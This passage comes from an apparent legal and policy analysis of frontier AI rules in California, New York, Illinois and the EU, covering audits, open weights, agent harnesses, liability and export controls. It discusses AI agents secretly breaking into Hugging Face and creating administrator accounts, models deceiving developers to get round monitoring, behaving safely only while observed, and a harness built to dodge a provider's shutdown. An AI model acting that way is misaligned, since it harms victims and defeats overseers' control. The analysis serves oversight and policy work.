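| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

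Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models in every state.

### When must a developer report a loss of control?

The three states define a critical safety incident in almost identical words. It can be any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
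- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer or user loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Deception does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The AI Kill Switch Act defines loss of control much more broadly and does not require injury.

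It is doubtful whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident to California. Nobody is known to have been injured, so only the clause on deception could apply. The exclusion for evaluations seems not to help OpenAI, because it was testing its agents' hacking ability, not their willingness to deceive the company. A prosecutor would still have to show that the agents used deception to defeat OpenAI's controls and that this increased the risk of a catastrophe. The administrator accounts that the agents created would be the obvious evidence.

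If the incident did qualify, OpenAI had until 4 August to report it, 15 days after it connected its agents to the break-in. If New York's law had been in force, its 72-hour deadline would have been 23 July, two days after OpenAI told the public. The shorter deadline might have mattered more in June, because the 72 hours start once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Regulators could have examined whether the alert of 27 June had already given OpenAI enough information.

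An earlier report might not have helped Hugging Face. None of the three laws requires a developer to tell the victim of an incident. They also exempt the reports from public-records requests, and the first anonymised summaries are due in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Officials may pass reports on to other authorities, but that would have helped only if a reader had recognised the connection to Hugging Face.

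Employees may notice a dangerous test result long before it becomes a reportable incident. California's SB 53 forbids developers to punish safety staff who warn the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An engineer who saw managers ignore the hidden break-ins could use that channel before the agent was released, so it is one of the few parts of SB 53 that might prevent a release.

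### Who checks the developer's own account?

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids the developer and auditor to have a financial interest in each other, or the developer to make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies.

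The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, where it has deviated from its duties and how good its internal controls are. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. An auditor could expose a company that ignored its own limit on hidden break-ins, but perhaps not until a year after the release. The auditor does not have to decide whether the model is safe, so a developer that follows a weak plan should still get a good report.

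Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, with the penalties shown above, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law requires a state agency to work out, by January 2028, how to recognise "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that no developer has to use such an organisation. A developer may still want to, because if somebody sues over harm from its model, an audit that meets a recognised standard counts as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence that the developer behaved well.

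The other law, AB 1405, requires California to open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits the law covers, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They must avoid conflicts of interest and may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. The agency can remove an auditor from the register for violations. Illinois will need qualified auditors a year before California's register has to open.

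Auditors may find it difficult to be independent of developers, even with enough money. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided for free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. The investigators used the credits to run a model from the same family as the one that had taken part in the attack. Few nonprofits could pay that much for a single inquiry. An auditor that relies on a developer's model to read thousands of agent messages also has to trust that the model does not overlook what related models did.

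### How does a developer in the EU decide that a risk is acceptable?

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test their models, including by attacking them, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect their models against theft. The article sets no limit on how much risk may remain. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Most of the leading American developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

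Under that chapter, a signatory goes through these steps before it releases a model:

1. It identifies the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. It defines measurable tiers for each compulsory risk, based mainly on what the model is able to do. At least one tier must lie above anything the model has reached.
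3. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. It compares the results with its tiers and leaves a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that may fail.
5. It decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

If the answer is no, the signatory has promised not to proceed. It must add safeguards, restrict the release or hold the model back, and then assess the risks again. The promise also covers further development and use, so the signatory may have to stop work on a model it has not released.

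In the example, the hidden break-ins would count as evidence of two of the compulsory risks, cyberattacks and loss of control. The developer might limit the agent's network access and improve its monitoring. It would then repeat the tests, and could release the model if the results fell within the tiers it had set itself, allowing for the margin. California's law would let the developer release the model without repeating the tests, unless it had committed to doing so in its plan.

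The weakness is that the company still chooses the tiers. It must justify them to the AI Office, which receives its safety plan and a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The office does not approve releases, but it can object afterwards and use the powers the Commission gained in August 2026 to restrict or withdraw a model. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators.

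The Code is not law, so breaking it is not automatically an offence. But a signatory that released a model after finding its risks unacceptable would struggle to persuade the Commission that it had complied with Article 55. A developer that has not signed must show that it manages its risks adequately in some other way. The maximum fine for breaking Article 55 is 3% of worldwide turnover, the same as for defying a demand to withdraw a model. For a company with a turnover of $47 billion, that is about $1.4 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

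The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents that involve a model. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Hugging Face's production systems were probably not critical infrastructure, but a cyberattack by a model fits the five-day category even if no one is injured.

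### What have American companies agreed to voluntarily?

Before a release, the federal government relies on the voluntary early-access framework in the executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat argued in Just Security that the order took the right approach but did not go far enough, because it did not make the framework binding. Officials who found the hidden break-ins through early access could ask the developer to wait. If the developer refused, they would need to use another power, as the Commerce Department did with export controls ten days after the order.

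On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, according to the Associated Press. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, but California's SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that falsely claims to follow the accord may therefore be breaking that law.

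Federal contracts can override these promises. A national security memorandum of 5 June requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no commercial entity can disable an AI system that national security staff depend on. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If a developer's safety plan committed it to withdrawing a dangerous model but its defence contract forbade this, the contract would prevail, and the Pentagon would keep using the model.

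### Should developers need permission to release a model?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a stronger rule in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* on 10 June 2026, two days before the government took his company's models offline. He called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He wrote that the government should have "the power to block or deter deployment" if a model presented unacceptable risks (quoted in Miami Herald, *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*).

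Anthropic had supported the laws in California, New York and Illinois. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei now considers transparency insufficient because Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, had shown that advanced models endanger banks, critical infrastructure and national security. His proposal is based on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which requires aircraft manufacturers to show that a new design meets safety standards before airlines can fly it. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, also asked in November for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues.

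A company that has spent heavily on training a model, and whose rivals are about to release theirs, has a strong motive to decide that one hidden break-in in 50 runs, as in the example, is tolerable. Under a disclosure law, the public can read about that decision only on the day the model is released. A regulator with the power to block the release could prevent the harm before any customer depended on the model. If officials had examined Fable 5 in May, Anthropic and the government could have argued about the jailbreak without cutting off anyone's access.

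Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the essay would revive accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Compulsory tests cost small developers proportionally more than large ones, but a threshold as high as 10^26 operations would exempt nearly all small companies because they cannot afford to train such models.

A better objection is distrust of the officials who would grant permission. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, faulted Anthropic for inviting far-reaching controls but called the June order a significant escalation in "the politicization of AI". Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "fear mongering" for the order. A government could punish a developer more quietly by withholding a licence than by withdrawing a popular product, because an unreleased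 model has no customers to protest.

There is also no agreed standard for a safe model. Aviation inspectors can rely on decades of accident investigations and engineering rules. In June, by contrast, the government and Anthropic looked at the same jailbreak and disagreed about whether it mattered. Even the FAA delegates much of its checking to manufacturers' employees, and it certified the Boeing 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. An AI regulator would also be tempted to delegate, since most people who understand the newest models work for the companies that build them.

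China requires prior approval for some AI services. Article 17 of the Interim Measures on generative AI requires a security assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and regulators apply this to most public chatbots. The tests concentrate on forbidden content, especially political content, so the model in the example could pass them, be registered and still break into computers as an agent.

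A licence would therefore be only as good as its tests. Evaluators can already measure fairly well whether a model can find software flaws or explain how to grow a pathogen, so a power to block releases is easiest to defend for those dangers. It is harder to defend for loss of control, where a pass may show only that the model behaved safely while it was being observed. Published criteria, a deadline for the decision and quick access to a court would answer much of Thierer's objection.

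### Can Washington override the state laws?

The Trump administration has tried since 2025 to stop states from setting their own AI rules. Developers complain about having to follow up to 50 sets of rules, and a state can in practice set policy for the whole country. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Alston & Bird reported that President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 to challenge state laws his administration considers burdensome. Hochul signed the original RAISE Act eight days later.

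An executive order cannot cancel a state law. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that this one requires further action by federal agencies or a court case to have that effect. The government would have to persuade a judge that the state law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. Congress has not passed a statute on catastrophic AI risk that SB 53 could conflict with. A developer could argue that California is unconstitutionally regulating business in other states, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld California's rules for pork from pigs raised elsewhere. New York made the RAISE Act less vulnerable to this argument by limiting it to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

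Congress could override the state laws by statute, and by March 2026 the White House was urging it to, according to Cooley. Congress had not done so by the start of December. The three states have also prepared for federal rules that would exist alongside their own. Each lets regulators accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of the state's, but Illinois allows this only if the federal rule also requires independent audits.

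The Democrats' midterm gains, including six more governorships, have made a complete override of state AI laws less likely. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, Trahan's reworked FRONTIER Act would override only those state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand safety incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. If Congress passed that version, New York could still restore the ban on risky releases that it dropped in March.

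## Do these duties bind people who publish models and agent software openly?

In both the EU and California, a laboratory that publishes the weights of a highly capable model has nearly the same duties as one that keeps its model on its own servers. People who modify a published model have far fewer duties, and people who publish only a harness have almost none. These differences come mostly from thresholds of training compute, which small modifications and harnesses never reach, and only slightly from open-source exemptions.

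### What does the EU exempt?

Article 53(2) of the AI Act exempts developers of openly licensed general-purpose models from writing technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. Article 54(6) exempts foreign developers of these models from appointing a representative in the EU. All of these developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

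The exemption removes no duty that would stop a dangerous release. The Act requires developers to test for and reduce serious risks only if their model is in the systemic-risk class, which the exemption does not cover. According to the European Commission's *Recital 104* page, the legislators did not consider transparency and an open licence a sufficient reason to excuse such a model. This makes sense, because a model that can break into computers can do so whether or not its weights are public.

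The rule matters for models such as Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and ranked fourth in the world in mid-July 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. If training it took more than 10^25 operations, Moonshot must assess and reduce its systemic risks and appoint an EU representative. Even below that threshold, the European Commission could designate the model as a systemic risk. The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive.

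Moonshot would have these duties even if it only uploaded the weights to someone else's website. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) hold the company that uploads its model responsible for it, not the site that hosts the file. Offering a free download counts as placing the model on the market if it is part of a commercial activity.

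Publishers also have to get their safeguards right before release. A company that hosts its model can partly make up for a weak safeguard by watching its customers and closing accounts, which a publisher cannot do once the weights are out. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that the EU's Code of Practice recognises how hard it is to monitor the misuse of published weights, and puts more emphasis on safeguards before release.

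Some publishers who rely on the exemption probably do not qualify for it. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model for free. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires large companies to pay. The licence may include reasonable safety restrictions. The developer may sell optional support but may not demand payment or personal data in return for the model. It must also publish the weights and explain the model's architecture and use.

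*Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), which examined models and datasets on Hugging Face, suggests that many publishers assume uploading a model is enough. It cites earlier research that found fewer than half of the models on the site had a model card, the page that normally describes a model and its limits.

### When does a modified model become someone else's responsibility?

A hobbyist can download a model, retrain it until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and upload the result. Under the Commission's guidelines, the hobbyist becomes the developer of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission looks at whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

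Suppose a laboratory trained the original with 3 × 10^26 operations. The hobbyist would have to use more than 10^26, enough to train a new frontier model under California's law. A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. Retraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^18 operations, and the threshold is about 17 million times higher. Some methods of removing safeguards edit the weights directly and need even less compute.

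If the hobbyist cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines use a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk. That is 30 times lower than the normal threshold in this example, so people who know less about the original model have a stricter limit. The hobbyist is still far below it, but a company that retrains a large model might not be.

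The one-third compute threshold does not fit the test behind it, because removing safeguards can greatly increase a model's systemic risk with very little compute. The European Commission calls the threshold only "indicative", so it could argue that the hobbyist has become a developer despite staying below it. That would be awkward, because its *General FAQ* assures people that they become responsible only in exceptional circumstances, when they exceed a third. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would have the final decision. Someone who uploads a model purely as a hobby could also argue that the rules for developers do not apply at all because there was no commercial activity.

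The guidelines deal with this problem better through the original developer's duties. They justify the threshold partly on the ground that the developer cannot reasonably foresee how a larger modification will change the risk, which implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones. A developer that plans to publish weights should therefore assume that somebody will remove the safeguards, and test the model without them. Developers that have signed the Code of Practice have promised not to publish a model if its risks without safeguards would be unacceptable.

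A company whose modification of a systemic-risk model exceeds the one-third threshold must notify the Commission and meet the duties for such models. Its documentation needs to cover only the modification, not the original model's training.

### Do the American thresholds leave out small publishers?

California's SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deploying a model includes letting others copy or modify it, so a large developer that publishes weights must follow its safety plan and publish its risk assessment, as it would for a hosted model. New York and Illinois have copied most of California's definitions.

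Only a handful of models so far exceed these laws' threshold of 10^26 operations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The firm reads the laws as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use. Moonshot would therefore be covered if one of its models passed the threshold, although California might have trouble collecting a fine from a company in Beijing. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so a developer can have safety duties for an open-weight model in Europe but none in California.

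A developer that passes the compute threshold but earns less than $500 million a year has lighter duties. It must report critical safety incidents and publish a basic report with each new model. According to the law firm ZwillGen, that report covers matters such as the developer's website and the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. A well-funded start-up could thus publish frontier weights without telling the public whether the model had broken out of a test. A California Assembly analysis shows that legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns.

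Fine-tuners, who retrain an existing model for a particular purpose, are almost certainly outside SB 53. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold for a frontier model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that a model's compute total includes both the original training and later fine-tuning. Without the requirement about the developer's own computing power, anyone who slightly altered a frontier model could therefore count as the developer of another one.

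SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a separate rule that would have covered fine-tuned models from 3 × 10^25 operations, according to another California Assembly analysis. That is 30% of the bill's main threshold, close to the EU's one-third rule, and the hobbyist would have been far below it too. The legislature will have regular chances to reconsider the rules. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that a state agency must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions.

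The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover most open publishers, whatever their size. The draft from the US House of Representatives covers only companies that offer a system through a hosted service or something similar. A download page does not fit that description well, because whoever downloads the weights runs the model. A company that also sold hosted access could be covered if it earned enough from the system. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could then order it to stop its own servers, but the company could not stop copies run by others.

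The draft bill exempts non-commercial use, so a research-only licence might help a publisher in the United States, but in the EU the same licence would disqualify the publisher from the open-source exemption. The release of weights is only one factor for DHS to consider when it updates the bill's definitions. The bill does not specify whether open release should count for or against including a company, so a later administration could use it either way.

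### Why do the rules miss agent software?

OpenClaw, the harness that switches to another model when a provider cuts it off, is open-source software. heyData, a compliance company, describes it as a framework that can open files, research on the web and control other programs without further instructions. Its publishers do not have to train a model to make it, so training compute is the wrong measure of what it can do. A harness will be below the EU and California training-compute thresholds however much power it gives to the model inside it.

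The AI Act might still cover OpenClaw as an AI system. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations, as a separate framework from the rules for systems. The system rules do not depend on compute. But the Act defines a system as something that infers outputs from its input, and OpenClaw, as a harness, cannot do that until an operator connects a model. The European Commission's *Recital 103* page includes tools and software among open-source "components", and that term seems to describe OpenClaw better in the form people download.

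This question may take some time to settle. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, found that neither the Act nor its draft technical standards use "agent" as a legal category. They also found no AI Office guidance specifically about agents as of early 2026. The Commission calls the views in its short answer on the subject "only preliminary".

If OpenClaw is an AI system, Article 2(12) exempts it unless it is high-risk, has a prohibited use or falls under the transparency rules in Article 50. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists this among four open-source exemptions in the Act. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that interact with people, and the Commission's guidance gives agents as an example, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI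 agents*. So a harness that chats or writes emails would probably lose the exemption. Its developer's main duty would then be to design it so that people, such as a customer of the mail-order firm who gets a false bill, know they are dealing with AI.

Another of the four exemptions, in Article 25(4), affects companies that build on a harness. Suppliers of tools for a high-risk system must normally agree in writing to give its developer the information and technical help needed to comply, but publishers of open-source tools are exempt. A company that turns OpenClaw into a recruitment agent will have to meet the high-risk rules from December 2027 without any right to help from OpenClaw's publishers.

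The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of software and connected devices, has no compute threshold, so it is more relevant to a harness. Since September 2026, companies that sell software have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, according to Smith's shorter guide, also titled *AI Agents Under EU Law*. Most of the other requirements, including secure design and regular updates, apply from 11 December 2027. The law does not cover volunteers who publish free software outside a commercial activity.

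The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has lighter rules for an "open-source software steward", a legal entity that gives sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use. An individual developer therefore cannot be a steward. From 11 December 2027, a steward must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities in software it helps to develop, but the authorities cannot fine it for breaking these rules. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, announced in February 2026 that a foundation would take over the project, and that foundation could well be a steward.

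Better security would help. LobsterPack's *The EU AI Act deadline is 4 months away*, a vendor's blog post, counted 512 known vulnerabilities in OpenClaw and claimed that one in five add-ons in its marketplace was malicious. Those figures may be unreliable, and the post concedes that later versions are safer. But the Cyber Resilience Act covers flaws that let attackers in, so a harness without such flaws would comply even if it carried out a reckless operator's instructions.

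### Can a victim sue the publisher?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and victims do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. It covers products first put on the market after 9 December 2026. Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the directive applies in full when a company distributes open weights as part of a commercial offering or builds them into a product that earns revenue.

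Liability is less clear when a laboratory gives away a model's weights and also sells hosted access to it. The AI Act's guidelines allow optional paid services, but they expressly do not apply to liability law. A court could reasonably decide that the free weights advertise the paid service and are therefore commercial. When a company builds exempt software into its own product, the company, not the volunteer who wrote the software, is liable for its defects.

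Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data that they do not use exclusively for work. Hugging Face could not have used it after the July break-in, and neither could a customer who paid a false bill, because losing money alone does not count. These victims would have to rely on other law, such as negligence, under which they can also sue a non-commercial publisher.

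In the United States, courts decide such claims under general rules on negligence and defective products. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports inconsistent results and advises companies to assume that the operator will be liable unless a contract provides otherwise. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still argue that they did not cause it. The guide overlooks this law when it states that no major jurisdiction had directly legislated on liability for agents' actions by mid-2026.

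Causation is where most claims against publishers are likely to fail. Imagine that a laboratory publishes a model, a hobbyist removes its safeguards, and a criminal runs the result in OpenClaw to attack a hospital. To win against the laboratory, the hospital would have to show three things:

- the criminal used this model, although no provider has a record of the requests;
- the original safeguards would have stopped the attack;
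- the criminal could not simply have used another model.

The last of these may be the hardest to prove. When Anthropic repeated the tests that led to the June export order, several other models found the same software flaws. A laboratory in court could commission a similar comparison.

Many US states also hold a seller strictly liable only if it is in the business of selling the product and the product reaches the user without substantial change. The hobbyist gives the model away, so is not in the business of selling it. The laboratory can point out that the hobbyist changed the model. In a negligence case, however, neither the change nor the crime automatically excuses the laboratory if both were foreseeable, and people have been removing safeguards from open models for years.

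The EU's directive makes proof easier for claimants. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effects excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume them once the claimant shows that they are likely. The laboratory can then try to rebut the presumption.

A plaintiff could argue that OpenClaw's publishers should not have designed the harness to switch automatically to a second model after a provider has cut off the agent for dangerous behaviour. The publishers would reply that the operator chose the backup models. That reply is fairly strong for a general-purpose tool, but would be much weaker for a harness advertised as a way to escape a shutdown.

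Licence disclaimers protect publishers mainly against their own users. OpenClaw's licence provides the software "as is" and excludes liability, so the mail-order firm would struggle to recover its losses from the project, but the firm's wrongly billed customers never accepted that licence. The EU's directive bars manufacturers from using contracts to limit their liability to injured people, and American courts often refuse to enforce disclaimers in cases of gross negligence.

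*Studying AI Act Mentions* found that publishers on Hugging Face who mention the AI Act often do so in a few sentences that claim compliance or say that users are responsible for it. Such statements cannot transfer the developer's duties under the Act to users.

### Three releases compared

In this table, the laboratory trained its model with 3 × 10^26 operations and earns more than $500 million a year. The hobbyist and the harness developer earn nothing from their releases.

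| Release | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | AI Kill Switch Act (draft) | Civil liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory publishes a frontier model's weights | All duties for models with systemic risk | Safety plan, risk assessment and incident reports | None, unless it also earns enough from hosted access | Strict liability in the EU if the release is commercial; negligence claims in the US |
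| A hobbyist removes the safeguards and uploads the result | Probably none, because of the one-third rule | None | None | Outside the EU directive; negligence claims possible, if the victim can find the hobbyist |
| A developer publishes a harness | At most a duty to make clear that people are dealing with AI | None | None | Outside the EU directive; negligence claims possible over a careless design |

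The laboratory is the only one of the three with a duty to prevent harm, although the hobbyist's change might be what makes the model dangerous. Extending the same duties to the hobbyist would achieve little, because few hobbyists could afford a safety evaluation and many publish under a pseudonym. Requiring the laboratory to test what its model can do without safeguards is more practical.

### Should open publishers have lighter duties?

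Supporters of exemptions argue that open models keep AI competitive. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* cites a letter of 22 July 2026 from the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies. In a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network, nearly half the respondents used open-weight models in their products. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and others argued that open models spread the gains from AI more widely and may improve security. Those companies also profit from selling the chips, servers and cloud services that run the models, but the Hugging Face incident supports their point about security. Hugging Face's analysts needed an open-weight model because hosted models refused to process the attack data.

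The Atlantic Council article recommends regulating "conduct, not code", which means punishing people who misuse a model instead of restricting its publication. This is sensible for a harness or a small model with many harmless uses, but less convincing for a model that could help someone cause mass casualties, because punishment comes too late and the attacker may be impossible to find.

The main argument against exemptions is that publication cannot be undone. Khawam (2026) warns in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours of the government's letter. If it had published the weights, it could not have withdrawn them, even if the jailbreak had been as serious as the government claimed. A mistake about an open model therefore lasts longer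 than the same mistake about a hosted one, which is a reason to test open models more strictly before release.

But a release adds little danger if equally capable weights are already available to download. That favours rules based on what a model can do, whatever its licence, and the AI Act comes fairly close to this by denying its open-source exemption to models with systemic risk. Thresholds also have to be updated as models improve, because one that captures a dangerous model today will later capture many that are no better than what anyone can already download.

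The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed in October 2026 that American laboratories get legal protection to cooperate on security without breaking competition law. In return, they would regularly publish capable open-weight models, but only after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. SB 53 does not require such a check before publication, which is irreversible. However, the proposal would bind only the laboratories that wanted the protection, and the institute describes Chinese laboratories as the default source of open-weight models.

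## Can a government forbid the publication of model weights?

US export rules do not apply to model weights that anyone may freely download, so the Commerce Department could not recall them with a letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June 2026. The department could rewrite those rules, but a ban on publication would then face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In October 2026, China's government proposed requiring licences to export the country's most capable models, but promised near-automatic approval for developers who publish them openly.

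### Why do US export rules leave out open weights?

The Export Administration Regulations exclude published material. Under 15 C.F.R. 734.7, unclassified technology or software counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website is enough. The Harvard Law Review essay on Fable 5 compares this exclusion to the one for informational materials in sanctions law, since both protect free access to information. A developer that approves each download, or forbids users to share the files, may not qualify for the exclusion.

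BIS can send an is-informed letter only about items its rules cover. If weights count as technology, it could try to stop a laboratory from publishing weights that are still on the laboratory's own servers. The laboratory could reply that the rules let anyone publish unclassified technology without permission. Once the weights are on a public website, the rules no longer cover them.

The Biden administration kept this exception in its 2025 rule on model weights. The rule would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It did not cover open weights. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, because foreigners could already download something better. The Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before most companies had to comply.

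To control open weights, the Commerce Department would have to add them to its control list and narrow the exception for published material. It can do both by regulation, without waiting for Congress, because the Export Control Reform Act has no equivalent of the Berman Amendment. The department has narrowed the exception before. Publication alone does not exempt some kinds of encryption software from the rules, and since 2020 it has not exempted ready-to-print 3D gun files posted online.

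An export rule would still cover only exports. The department could treat posting weights on the open internet as an export, as it does with gun files, because posting makes them available to foreigners. But an American who gives another American a hard drive containing the weights exports nothing. Congress would have to pass a statute to forbid that transfer.

### What have courts decided about code?

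The main cases began with encryption, which the US government once controlled as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program in the early 1990s and wanted to publish its source code. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. In 1999 a panel of the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled for him 2–1.

The panel held that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, so the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and did not guarantee a quick decision or prompt review by a judge. The panel did not decide whether the object code that computers run was also speech. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did.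 The *Bernstein* opinion is not binding, though it remains influential.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is binding only in the four states of the Sixth Circuit. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. But it also held that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. It sent the case back to the lower court because the rules had changed.

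*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) would help the government more. Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit accepted that computer programs can be speech. It still upheld an order that forbade Corley to post the program or link to it, because copyright law restricted what the program did when run, regardless of the ideas it conveyed.

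Litigation over 3D-printed guns has produced no clear answer. In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to take down its files for a plastic pistol. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit refused in 2016 to suspend that demand while the case continued. It reasoned that publication could do permanent harm to national security, whereas the company would lose its rights only temporarily if it eventually won. The court did not decide whether the files were speech. After a 2018 settlement and lawsuits by several states, the government moved control of the files to the Commerce Department.

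A 2018 New Jersey law makes it a crime to give files for printing guns to anyone who is not a licensed manufacturer. Defense Distributed also challenged this law, and in early 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of its case. The court held that the First Amendment does not automatically protect all code, and that a court has to examine what particular code communicates and how people use it. This is the least favourable of these rulings for a publisher of weights, because the publisher would have to explain what the weights express.

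### Are weights speech?

None of these cases involved a language model. Weights differ importantly from source code, which a programmer chooses line by line and other programmers can read. Training produces the individual weights without anyone choosing them, and a person who read every parameter of Kimi K3 would learn almost nothing.

A publisher could answer that nobody can read the data on a compact disc either, yet the First Amendment protects the music. Sharing weights also communicates knowledge, at least between scientists. Researchers study weights to find out how models work, and they publish modified weights so that others can check their results.

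The comparison with music is limited, because a recording always plays the same song, while a model produces something new in response to each request. A model running inside an agent can also break into a computer without communicating anything to a person. In that respect, weights are more like a machine part, or a file that makes a 3D printer produce a gun. But unlike a machine part, a model also produces text, and most people download models for that purpose.

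Weights fit neither comparison well. A court following *Junger* and *Corley* would probably give them some protection and then consider what the government was trying to prevent. A court following the Third Circuit might protect a researcher who shares weights to support a scientific paper, but not a company that offers the same file as a product.

### How strictly would a court judge a ban?

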